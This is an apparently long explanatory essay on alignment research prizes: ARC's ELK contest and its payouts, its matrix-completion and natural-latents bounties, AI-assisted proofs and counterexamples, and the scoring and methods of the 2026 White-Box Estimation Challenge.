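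ARC answered that scrambling multiplies the computation the simulator needs by a fixed factor, while the honest translation could need more by any factor. If scrambling makes the simulator use a million times as much computation, the breaker can imagine a translation that uses a billion times as much. The entrant accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules but still expected the detection method to work in practice. ARC judged proposals only on whether they could fail, so the losing ones may include some that would work on real systems.

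ARC also conceded that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes that it didn't have time to correct.

### What ARC paid

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals before 14 January, and ARC paid $70,000 for the best of them. Sam Marks received $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri and an anonymous entrant known as P received $10,000 each, and Maria Shakhova received $5,000. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. ARC counted eight winners but listed only seven.

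By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. The $11,000 in retroactive awards seems to be separate from this total, because it included payments of $2,000 and $3,000, which don't fit either category.

ARC paid an average of $1,391 per proposal, including those that won nothing. The earlier AI Alignment Prize paid about $600 per entry, and the later AI Alignment Awards paid about $560. ARC's average fell from $2,333 for the first 30 proposals to $1,222 for the other 167. The rising bar could explain the drop, but so could the change in standards or the strongest entrants entering early.

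Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, including reading ARC's report. At that pace, the average payout of $1,391 per proposal is $46 to $70 an hour. A researcher who earns $8,000 a month makes about $46 an hour, so on average the contest paid at least as well as her job. Her actual earnings could have been far from that average, since 141 of the 197 proposals earned nothing.

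Karnofsky's own proposals would have won $15,000, or $500 to $750 an hour, but he was on ARC's board and couldn't accept a prize. His hourly estimate may not be typical. He had almost no formal technical education, which probably slowed him down, but he had already spent a lot of time discussing AI safety with Christiano. He did much of the thinking on walks and said it felt like leisure, so he may not have given up much paid work.

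### New ideas and new researchers

The prize was expensive if ARC wanted only new ideas. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that ARC hadn't seen, and their number and quality surprised it. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how often entrants would arrive at the same ones. If each proposal took 25 hours, entrants did about two and a half years of full-time work in total, much of it repeating ARC's work or each other's.

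ARC learned a little about the problem from the repetition. If many people search separately and keep returning to the same few ideas, they are less likely to have all missed a simple solution. But the entrants weren't really independent, because they had all learned about ELK from the same long report, which described ARC's favourite approaches in detail and probably steered them towards similar ideas.

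ARC had also said from the start that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and that it would reward ideas it already knew. By that standard, entries that repeated those ideas were partly a success, since someone who independently reaches ARC's third or fourth idea has understood why the first two fail. Karnofsky wasn't excited about his proposals as solutions, but he felt he had come to understand the report well enough to criticize its details.

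The money may also have encouraged people to continue. One recipient, who had joined LessWrong about a month earlier, wrote that an award made them want to try harder at ELK. One of the retroactive winners suggested that ARC transfer 25% of his prize to Viteri, and believed that it had. In a comment on ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. That makes Viteri's comment responsible for half of the idea's expected value, and splitting that half equally between the two of them gives Viteri 25%.

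Winners could also expect a free trip to California to meet each other and a chance of a job at ARC, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that funds work on risks to humanity's future, helped pay for a retreat. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the grant as $72,000 in the highlights of *April 2023* and $54,543 in the detailed entry. Asya Bergal, who assessed the grant, reasoned that the winners were presumably more likely than most people to be able to contribute to alignment, and that retreats with professional researchers had a good record of drawing people into the work.

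At least one winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC and co-wrote the paper on estimating rare failures with Gabriel Wu. But he was already a researcher at OpenAI when he entered the contest, so it didn't introduce him to AI research. Sam Marks is a more encouraging example. He was a graduate student in mathematics when he won the largest first-round prize. He wrote a post on the subject that April, which LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page lists, and later joined Anthropic to work on alignment.

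Neither case shows what effect the contest had, since both men might have made the same moves without it. There seems to be no public record of what all the other winners did next, or of how many losing entrants went into alignment. If, hypothetically, the contest brought in three people who would otherwise have stayed out, ARC paid about $91,000 for each, slightly less than a year's pay at $8,000 a month. If it brought in nobody, most of the money went to people who learned about the problem but didn't go on to study it.

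### ELK since the contest

When Christiano and colleagues published the problem, they hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards a solution or a clear understanding of why ELK is hard. In April 2022 Mark Xu, who helped write the report, put the chance of fully solving ELK in the worst case at perhaps one in three. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a solution by some simple trick but hadn't found any fundamental obstacle.

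Some critics doubted the whole approach. One commenter on the results argued that many models always fit the same data, so a solution has to assume something about a model's structure, and that requiring a method to work for every model rules out the most promising methods. Nate Soares of MIRI worried that an AI system might suddenly become much more capable and start using concepts that its reporter couldn't translate. If the reporter became equally capable at the same time, people would need some new reason to trust it.

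ARC went on to study how to draw conclusions from incomplete mathematical arguments, which it described at the time as central to its approach to ELK. It has since adopted a broader aim, which MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes as explaining neural networks mechanistically.

Others have taken up the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page describes the research group's project to find out what trained models represent internally, without relying on their answers to questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed building AI systems that can be trusted not to lie when they express high confidence. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a summary of talks, his approach doesn't fully solve ELK but is meant to provide a strong enough guarantee for safety.

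As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution that works in the worst case. Longterm Wiki, an undated online reference of limited authority, reports that after more than three years no proposal had survived ARC's game, and that some researchers suspect the problem has no solution. The game can't prove that no solution exists, because the failure of 197 proposals doesn't mean that every other proposal must fail.

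## Bounties on exact mathematical questions

In 2023, the year after the ELK contest, ARC tried a much narrower kind of prize, offering $5,000 for the answer to each of two questions about incomplete tables of numbers. Neither question mentions AI, so a mathematician could answer either without knowing anything about alignment.

### Filling in a matrix

This table gives the correlations between daily temperatures in three invented towns, with one value missing. A correlation of 1 means two temperatures rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 means one rises in exact proportion as the other falls.

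| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1 | 0.9 | ? |
| Town B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Town C | ? | 0.9 | 1 |

The missing value, the correlation between A and C, must lie between 0.62 and 1. If A's temperature closely follows B's, and B's closely follows C's, then A's must follow C's to some extent. If the correlation between A and C were 0, and each temperature had a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, then A's temperature minus B's plus C's would have a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6. This is impossible because a variance is an average of squares, which can't be negative.

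Mathematicians call a table like this a symmetric matrix. A symmetric matrix *M* is positive semidefinite (PSD) if it gives no weighted sum of the quantities a negative variance, meaning *v*ᵀ*Mv* ≥ 0 for every list of weights *v*. A completion fills in the missing entries. Here, any number from 0.62 to 1 gives a PSD completion.

Some incomplete matrices have no PSD completion. This happens if we add a fourth town, D, whose temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with C's and −0.9 with A's. Each known value looks reasonable by itself, but the correlations with B require the correlation between A and C to be at least 0.62, while the correlations with D require it to be −0.62 or less. In a matrix with thousands of rows, a conflict like this could involve a long chain of entries.

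ARC's first question was whether an algorithm could decide, in about *nm* steps, whether a partly known *n* × *n* matrix has a positive semidefinite (PSD) completion. The algorithm would be given *m* entries of the matrix, including the whole diagonal.

The second question starts from a complete matrix *A*. Multiplying *A* by its transpose, which is *A* with its rows and columns swapped, always gives a PSD matrix, *AA*ᵀ. The algorithm receives *A* and a list of *m* positions, and must produce a PSD matrix that agrees with *AA*ᵀ in those positions, again in about *n* × *m* steps. *AA*ᵀ itself is a valid answer, but computing all of it takes too long. With 1,000 rows and 5,000 listed positions, the algorithm can take about 5 million steps, while the textbook way to multiply two matrices of that size takes about a billion.

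As with some of the Millennium Prizes, a solver could also win with a negative answer, by proving that no algorithm is fast enough. The proof could rely on any assumption about computational difficulty that had already appeared in the literature. For the first question, it was enough to show that the task is at least as hard as multiplying full matrices or testing whether a full matrix is PSD. ARC first said the offer would last three months, then said it intended to keep it open until the end of September. It would also consider smaller prizes for anything that helped it solve the problems or realize it should give up on them.

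### Why ARC wanted the answers

The questions came out of ARC's work on incomplete mathematical arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the heuristic estimator, a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity from an incomplete argument and revises the estimate as the argument is extended. Its basic rule is to treat two things as independent until there is a reason not to.

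Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. Treating *n* and *n* + 2 as independent gives a first estimate that both are prime about once in 196 tries. But if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which doubles the estimate to one in 98. Multiples of 3 rule out more pairs than independence would suggest, which lowers it to about one in 131. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about one in 150, which agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

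Christiano and colleagues asked whether any general procedure could accept good arguments of this kind without accepting spurious ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Research update* on later work still described the heuristic estimator as a "hypothetical algorithm". ARC hoped to use one on neural networks, for example to estimate the variance of a network's output.

An incomplete argument about *AA*ᵀ might compute only *m* of the matrix's entries. Each entry takes about *n* multiplications, so the argument takes about *n* × *m* steps, and ARC wanted an estimator that took about as many. Under the presumption of independence, the estimator would fill every gap with zero. As the example of the three towns shows, this can imply a negative variance, even though it is easy to prove that *AA*ᵀ never does. To build an estimator that never makes this mistake, ARC needed a fast way to find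 PSD completions.

### How the terms changed

The specification needed several corrections, even though it was far more exact than anything in the ELK contest. ARC first thought that a solver could delete any row whose diagonal entry was unknown. A reader replied with the matrix whose rows are (?, 1) and (1, 0). Deleting the first row and column leaves a single zero, which is PSD. But the full matrix has no PSD completion, because the zero means that the second variable never varies, so its covariance with the first can't be 1.

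ARC suggested a fix for zeros on the diagonal. Jacob Hilton, an ELK prizewinner, then found a similar problem in a matrix with no zeros, and ARC changed the question so that the solver always knows the diagonal.

A small change in the terms could also have made the second question trivial. One reader found a quick solution for the case where the diagonal doesn't have to match. For each required entry, you build a small PSD matrix that contains it, then add all the matrices together. The sum matches the required off-diagonal entries, but its diagonal is too large.

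Precision caused more trouble. ARC allowed an algorithm to accept a matrix that was very slightly short of PSD, but it wanted the computation to grow only logarithmically as the permitted error shrank. Cutting the error from one in a thousand to one in a million might then double the computation, whereas growth in proportion to the precision would multiply it by a thousand. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos argued that logarithmic growth would be hard to achieve, because filling the gaps with zeros turns the question into one about the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that is mostly zeros, and the usual fast methods for finding that eigenvalue slow down too much at high precision. They said this argument was only suggestive.

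ARC came to agree, and said it would pay for an algorithm that only had to distinguish matrices with no PSD completion from those with a completion that was PSD by some margin. But it also said it didn't expect any new submission to win and wouldn't recommend that anyone start working on the problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Matrix completion prize results* reports that nobody fully solved either problem. ARC made three $500 awards, to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, to Bagchi and Stavrianos for their analysis, and to Shalev Ben-David for connecting the task to calculating the gamma-2 norm, a known quantity.

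By then ARC also no longer expected a natural estimator to avoid negative variances for every weighted sum at once, the property that had motivated the questions. Eric Neyman of ARC had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He proved that no fast estimator can have ARC's other desired properties and also turn every general proof that a quantity is never negative into estimates that are never negative, unless two classes of problems, P and PP, are the same. P contains the problems that computers can solve quickly. PP includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of a circuit's possible inputs make it output 1, which hardly any computer scientist expects to be quickly solvable.

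ARC settled for a weaker requirement. The estimator can fill the gap between towns A and C with zero, as long as it corrects itself when it is asked about A minus B plus C and given a proof that its variance isn't negative. It may still be wrong about sums it hasn't been asked about. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later developed a different requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates for some kind of expression were predictably 5 too high, it should already have subtracted 5.

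### Failure or cheap information

The $5,000 bounty gave experts little financial reason to try. It would cover less than three weeks of work for a researcher who could earn $8,000 a month, and ARC expected a correct solution to be about as clear as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Anyone who spent the summer on the original version was working on something that ARC had come to consider probably impossible.

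On the other hand, ARC spent only $1,500, less than a week's pay for the same researcher. In return it got an argument that changed its mind about precision and some evidence that it hadn't overlooked a simple solution. It had said from the start that it would value help in giving up. ARC describes the contest as part of a year spent finding out which properties a heuristic estimator needs.

How much ARC should have learned from the lack of a solution depends on how many able people tried. Suppose ARC initially thought there was a 30% chance that a simple solution existed. If the bounty had a 70% chance of finding any such solution, its failure should lower ARC's estimate to about 11%. If only a few people looked seriously and the bounty's chance was 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. A funder can't easily tell which case applies, because people who try for a month and fail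 may never report it.

Before offering any money, ARC also posted the problem on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and it didn't know how much that had helped. Some of the useful comments might have arrived without a bounty. Neyman's theorem, which supported the same change of plan, came from a salaried researcher. The bounty was still good value at $1,500, but it could not have replaced ARC's own research.

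### A $500 conjecture

John Wentworth, a judge in the AI Alignment Awards, and David Lorell offered a smaller bounty in April 2025. They study "natural latents", variables that capture what different parts of the world have in common.

Suppose someone rolls a die with an unknown bias in two batches of 500. Once you know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. You can also estimate the bias nearly as well from either batch alone as from both together. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell are interested in such variables because they help show when one agent can express another's concepts in terms of its own.

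But you can't learn the bias to ten decimal places from 500 rolls, so neither batch fully determines it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like this "stochastic" and would prefer a "deterministic" one, which either batch determines almost completely. Rounding the bias helps, but the two batches then stay slightly dependent even after you know the rounded value. They conjectured that if there is a stochastic natural latent with a certain error, there is also a deterministic one with an error at most a small multiple of it.

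The sponsors offered $500 for a proof. A proof with two or three times the original error would be fine, but a much larger multiple would be a "judgement call". A counterexample might earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ended hope for similar conjectures. The sponsors therefore still had important decisions to make, even though every condition was written as a formula.

In May they added another $500 for a stronger conjecture whose proof would also settle the first. To encourage entrants to share partial results, they said they might divide that money among people who had posted major steps towards a solution. This gives entrants less reason to keep their progress secret, but the sponsors must then judge how much each step contributed. One reader soon sketched a possible counterexample to the stronger conjecture and suggested a looser wording.

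The prize money was tiny compared with what the sponsors spent on their own work. Wentworth and Lorell worked on the first conjecture for most of four months, which at $8,000 a month each comes to about $64,000. In August 2025 they closed the bounty because they believed they had found a proof, which they published as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

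Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in one step of the proof, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They had planned to try for the bounty, but it closed just before they started, so they studied the proof instead and found the flaw after about 20 hours. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they showed that the error in that step could be arbitrarily large.

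ARIA, a British government research agency, gave a grant for Harwood's part of the work. The bounty's sponsors were responsible for checking the proof, but in this case they had written it themselves, and nobody had offered a reward for finding a mistake.

Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They couldn't prove the conjecture, but guessed that an automated theorem prover might do so within a year or two.

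Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a Lean proof that he had produced over about a month with the help of language models. The proof shows that a multiple of 1,771 is always enough. He didn't write it out in prose because he considered it unfit for human readers. If somebody had submitted it for the $500, the sponsors would have faced an awkward decision, since it proves the conjecture in a sense, but with a multiple several hundred times larger than "2 or 3".

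Other people then used AI models to lower the multiple to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7, without any bounty. A separate computer calculation indicated that the true value is above 2, so the searches that gave 1.82 had missed the worst cases. One participant admitted to spending many AI tokens on the problem, though they didn't think it was particularly important to the wider research programme. People like to work on a precise target with a score that anyone can improve, so a funder can't assume that the effort a problem attracts reflects the value of its answer.

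### The matching sampling principle

In 2023 a reader tried ARC's matrix questions on GPT-4. It offered a solution to the first, but when asked to check its work, it apologized for its errors and reported that the problem was open. Three years later, AI models were settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials. Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample in July 2026 and credited it partly to Anthropic's model Fable. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks of points and lines.

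The Alignment Research Center's own research changed in the same way. By 2025, the center's main aim was to estimate a network's average output, such as its chance of causing a catastrophe, by understanding the network's structure. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate each chance separately with a few million samples and multiply them to get one in a billion billion. Someone who only runs the network and counts catastrophes would need about a billion billion samples.

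ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a method reasoning from a computation's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. For a network with parameters θ, the estimator receives θ, an explanation of the network's structure that isn't much longer than θ, and a tolerance ε. It has to meet three requirements:

1. It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
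2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is "mechanistic".

For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its squared error can be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. Averaging 10,000 random runs achieves the same squared error on average.

The principle therefore depends mostly on what "mechanistic" means, which ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the answer from the network's structure and doesn't assume that the inputs it has tried are typical. Suppose a simple argument gives an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would revise its estimate only for those hundred inputs, out of perhaps billions, so its average would stay very close to 0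 until it was given an explanation of why the others should also give 1.

ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole because the explanation could state the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. ARC closed the loophole by giving the network a second input, which works like a randomly chosen question, and requiring the estimator to do well on average over all the questions. If the question is 100 bits long, there are too many possible questions for a short explanation to list every answer.

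A bounty on this principle would need to include the third requirement, because ordinary sampling would essentially meet the terms without it. But including it would create a serious problem, because entrants would have to guess what ARC means by "mechanistic".

### The counterexample of December 2026

ARC hoped to get around the missing definition by proving something stronger. The squared error of sampling after *k* runs is, on average, the variance divided by *k*. Adding up these errors for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the variance multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows without limit, but so slowly that the first million terms add up to only about 14. ARC calls roughly this running total the cumulative squared error. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which would require the estimator to beat sampling by a small but definite margin.

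Finite cumulative squared error is a purely formal property, so ARC could have told AI systems to search for estimators with this property, hoping those estimators would be mechanistic. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that ARC found such estimators for several problems, including the fraction of possible answers that satisfy a random logic formula. On 4 December they reported that the general conjecture is very likely false.

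An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample during a collaboration with ARC, which had worked on the topic for about six months and was about to release its paper. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up random data. Extending it to the main version, which counts computing time, may need an extra assumption about computational difficulty.

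ARC checked the counterexample in Lean and studied it closely enough to be confident that it reveals a fundamental obstacle and doesn't rely on a trick of wording. It doesn't disprove the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues describe it as only a small setback for ARC's agenda. They haven't taken the time to present it properly. They published the paper in roughly its original form and put a short AI-generated summary of the counterexample in a footnote to their announcement.

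The formal target also had a weakness unrelated to the counterexample. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often beat sampling by the same kind of margin. They aren't mechanistic, so an AI system searching for finite cumulative squared error could have found a method that met the target but from which ARC would have learned nothing about structure.

Work on the conjecture took about a person-year, which would cost $96,000 at $8,000 a month. Hilton and colleagues call this work a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

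### What a bounty can still buy

If ARC had posted the conjecture with a $10,000 reward and moved on to something else, it would have paid nothing until somebody had an answer. For that reason, a bounty seems better than a salary when a machine may soon answer the question. But ARC would also have missed the estimators that its researchers found while working on the conjecture, and those may be worth more than the conjecture itself.

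The solver also needs access to a good enough model. The model that found the counterexample wasn't public, and ARC thanks two OpenAI employees for their help, including Gabriel Wu, a former ARC intern. An outsider who wanted the $10,000 might not have had that help. If a public model can settle a question in an afternoon, the funder can use the model directly and doesn't need a bounty.

Between those cases, a bounty can pay for a person's skill and patience in using the models. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting Fable to prove the natural latents conjecture, then another week trying to get the argument into Lean, and gave up. Lorell succeeded after about a month. The bounty for such work could be far smaller than one for a few months of original mathematics, but $500 still wouldn't pay for a month of work.

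Checking matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In 2023 ARC expected few incorrect entries and planned to apply a higher standard if it received more than five. A funder would be unwise to expect so few now, when anyone can generate a plausible proof in minutes. Requiring entries in Lean moves most of the checking to the entrants, though somebody still has to certify that the formal statement matches the intended question, as with the Riemann hypothesis. For the natural latents conjecture, a second researcher had independently written a formal statement before Lorell published his, and Lorell's proof also established that version. A funder could commission two formal statements in advance from people who don't consult each other.

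A funder might also pay for a proof that people can learn from. One participant in the natural latents work argued that if the true multiple is about 2, a proof that it is at most 500 probably relies on steps that reveal little about the problem, whereas a proof of a nearly exact bound would explain much more. A bounty for the smallest proven multiple could reward some of this explanatory value, but the funder would still need judges to reward a clear explanation.

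Definitions are harder to obtain with a prize. ARC could offer one for a formal definition of "mechanistic" and publish a list of test cases. The definition would have to include ARC's layer-by-layer estimator, exclude sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo, and rule out explanations that merely state the answer. This would resemble the ELK contest more than the matrix bounty, except that AI models could now do much of the breakers' work by searching for counterexamples to each proposal. A definition might pass every test and still not help researchers find estimators for trained networks, so ARC's researchers would have to decide whether to pay for it.

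## Contests scored by a program

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs AI competitions. ARC couldn't define "mechanistic" precisely enough to offer a bounty for it, but it could measure how accurately an estimator predicts a network's average output. A program scores every entry, and entrants may use any method, including sampling. ARC expected the best methods to reason from a network's structure, in line with its matching sampling principle, but the score doesn't depend on whether they do. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, its earlier prizes were either more educational or less central to its research.

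### The task and the score

Each network has *L* layers of *n* neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation known as ReLU. AIcrowd writes the network as

*h*⁽⁰⁾ = *X*, *h*⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(*W*⁽ˡ⁾*h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for *l* = 1, …, *L*

where *X* is a list of *n* random inputs and *W*⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of weights for layer *l*. The inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are random too, with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, but they stay the same from one run of the network to the next.

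An entrant submits a program that reads the weights and predicts the average output of every neuron in the last layer. Suppose a neuron gives 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four equally likely inputs, so its average is 1. A prediction of 1.1 has a squared error of 0.01. The grader averages the squared errors of all *n* neurons and then adjusts for computing:

score = mean squared error × max(0.5, *C*/*B*)

*C* is the number of operations the program uses and *B* is its budget. The multiplier is 0.8 for a program that uses 80% of its budget and 0.5 for one that uses 10%. Lower scores are better. If a program goes over budget on a network, the grader replaces its predictions for that network with zeros.

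Nobody has an exact formula for the true averages, so the organizers estimated them by running each network many times. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports roughly a billion runs per network, which used about 15,000 times an entrant's computing budget.

### What plain sampling achieves

An entrant could simply run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. Each layer needs *n*² multiplications and about as many additions, so one run takes about 2*n*²*L* operations. Dividing the budget by this number gives the number of runs an entrant can afford:

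| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer (*n*) | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers (*L*) | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations per run (2*n*²*L*) | 1.05 million | 4.19 million | 33.6 million |
| Budget | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Affordable runs | 64,850 | 64,850 | 65,536 |

The networks changed a lot between phases, but the budget always allowed about 65,000 runs. Averaging that many runs gives an expected squared error of the neuron's variance divided by 65,000.

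One entrant calculated that the variance in the Phase 1 networks averaged about 0.0405, which predicts an error of about 624 billionths. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the grader ran its own sampler for comparison and got 647 billionths. The typical prediction was therefore off by about 0.0008. The census, a survey of other entrants' methods by a security engineer who also took part, is useful but unreviewed. Its author used a language model to help digest the material.

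An entrant who uses plain sampling can't improve their score by using less of the budget. Halving the number of runs doubles the squared error and halves the multiplier, so the score stays the same until the multiplier reaches its minimum. To beat plain sampling, an entrant has to get more accuracy from each operation.

Unlike a sampler's error, a formula's error doesn't depend on the number of runs. Suppose a formula uses 1% of the budget and has an error of 1,000 billionths (an invented figure). It scores 500 if the minimum multiplier is 0.5, but 100 if the minimum is 0.1. Lower scores are better, so a good sampler that scores 200 would beat the formula with the 0.5 minimum but lose to it with the 0.1 minimum.

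AIcrowd's challenge page gives the minimum multiplier as 0.5, but the Phase 1 scores imply that it was then about 0.1, since one entry that used 10.95% of its budget had a multiplier of 0.1095. The organizers had good reason to set a minimum, because without one a useless program that used almost none of its budget could win. But no principle determines what the minimum should be, and the choice affects which kind of method wins.

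### Phases and prizes

The warm-up opened on 28 May without prize money. Phase 1 ran from 18 June into August and offered $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the three best scores. Phase 2 doubled these amounts and closed on 17 October. Each phase also had a judged award for the best algorithmic idea, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. These prizes totaled $150,000, of which $120,000 depended on scores alone. AIcrowd added smaller awards, typically between $500 and $5,000, for people who helped other entrants or improved the contest.

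The Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned to give the judged award to the method that most improved its understanding of the problem. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC would look for new mechanistic ideas that had clearly improved an entry's score, and was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody can decipher. The award partly addressed the problem that paying for one measurable task leads people to neglect others, but it made up only a fifth of the main prize money.

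The organizers choose the winner by running submissions on new networks that nobody has seen, not by the public leaderboard. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, they explain that each team can choose up to two submissions for this final run, which uses enough networks to separate close scores.

AIcrowd planned to announce the winners on 1 October. It later extended the contest, and one participant gave 15 November as the new date. As of early December 2026, neither phase's final results appear to be public. A workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, was due on 11–12 December.

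Phase 1 had 311 entrants, according to *predicting a network without running* by jamesrahenry, who came 133rd. The prize money works out to about $160 per entrant, or three and a half hours' pay for the researcher who earns $8,000 a month. Many entrants worked far longer than that, and one described making 332 submissions. The turnout also compares well with that of ARC's ELK contest, which received 197 proposals for nearly twice the money offered in Phases 1 and 2 combined.

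### Which methods did well

In the warm-up, the best entries were mostly variants of ARC's own layer-by-layer method, combined with small trained networks that used its results. ARC knew this method got worse as networks got deeper, so for Phase 1 it raised the number of layers from 8 to 32, hoping entrants would find a better way to reason about deep networks. Most of the leading entrants whose methods are known instead found better ways to sample the networks.

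These are some public scores from the end of Phase 1, as the census gives them:

| Entry | Method | Score (billionths) |
|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | 18 |
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread inputs, with a correction from formulas | 91 |
| Team SOX | Sampling that skips predictable neurons | 155 |
| The grader's own sampler | Random inputs | 647 |
| Team Puffi's second entry | Formulas only | 1,653 |
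| keenanpepper | A trained network that imitates the formulas | 1,950 |

Several teams used a shortcut that depends on ReLU. If you double every input to one of these networks, every output doubles too. The average output is therefore the average length of the input multiplied by the average output over all inputs of length one. The average length has an exact formula (it is just under 16 when *n* is 256), so the program only has to sample directions.

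It can then choose directions that are more evenly spread than random ones. At least four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions and their opposites. Directions from different groups are also nearly perpendicular, at angles of about 86 or 94 degrees. In Team Puffi's tests, ordinary random inputs gave more than twice the error of a set like this.

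One entrant, Kellen Heraty, proved that no fixed set of the same size could do more than about 0.02% better, at least in an idealized model of very wide networks and if no direction has a negative weight. But ednacob's entry had about a fifth of the error of the best known set. The entry may adapt its directions or their weights to each network, though ednacob hadn't published an explanation.

Team SOX reduced the computation needed by finding neurons with predictable behaviour. A neuron that is almost always off contributes nothing, and one that is almost always on just passes on a weighted sum. The program can handle both with few operations and use the rest on the neurons in between. Other teams later combined this idea with evenly spread directions.

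Formulas did badly because a small error in the average at one layer passes to the next without shrinking, so the errors from all 32 layers add up. One entrant tested how much a formula could improve if its internal estimates were replaced with the true values at every layer. With perfect averages and correlations, it would have scored 55, still worse than ednacob's 18. With perfect values for two more features of each neuron's distribution as well, it would have scored about 8, better than any entry left on the final public board. ARC's approach could therefore still win in principle, but nobody knows how to track those features accurately through so many layers.

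Team Puffi's second Phase 1 entry may be the most useful to ARC, although it scored worse than plain sampling. ARC's method needs far more computation to track finer features of the distribution, because a complete fourth-level description involves about *n*⁴ numbers, or 4.3 billion for these networks. Team Puffi kept at most four patterns and used them to rebuild the rest at each layer. This reduced the error in the last layer by 77% compared with ARC's third-level method, and it also did better than the fourth-level version with about 1/200 of the computation.

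Team Puffi would get no score-prize money for that improvement. The judges could still reward it, but according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC planned to review about the top ten submissions, possibly more. To find better formulas, the judges would have to look much further down the leaderboard, which is full of samplers.

### Changing the problem to suit the method

ARC's researchers still expected formulas to win eventually. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges that variations on sampling tended to do best in Phase 1. The organizers therefore made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's compete.

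A comparison by jamesrahenry after Phase 1 suggested that this would help. It tested formulas against plain sampling on networks of different sizes, with the same amount of computing for each. At 256 neurons and 32 layers, they were about equal. At 1,024 neurons, formulas stayed ahead until the network had at least 48 layers, and Phase 2 used only 16. But the comparison allowed far fewer runs than the contest did, and more runs improve sampling but not a formula. The sampling also used ordinary random inputs, which made it easier to beat than sampling with the evenly spread ones.

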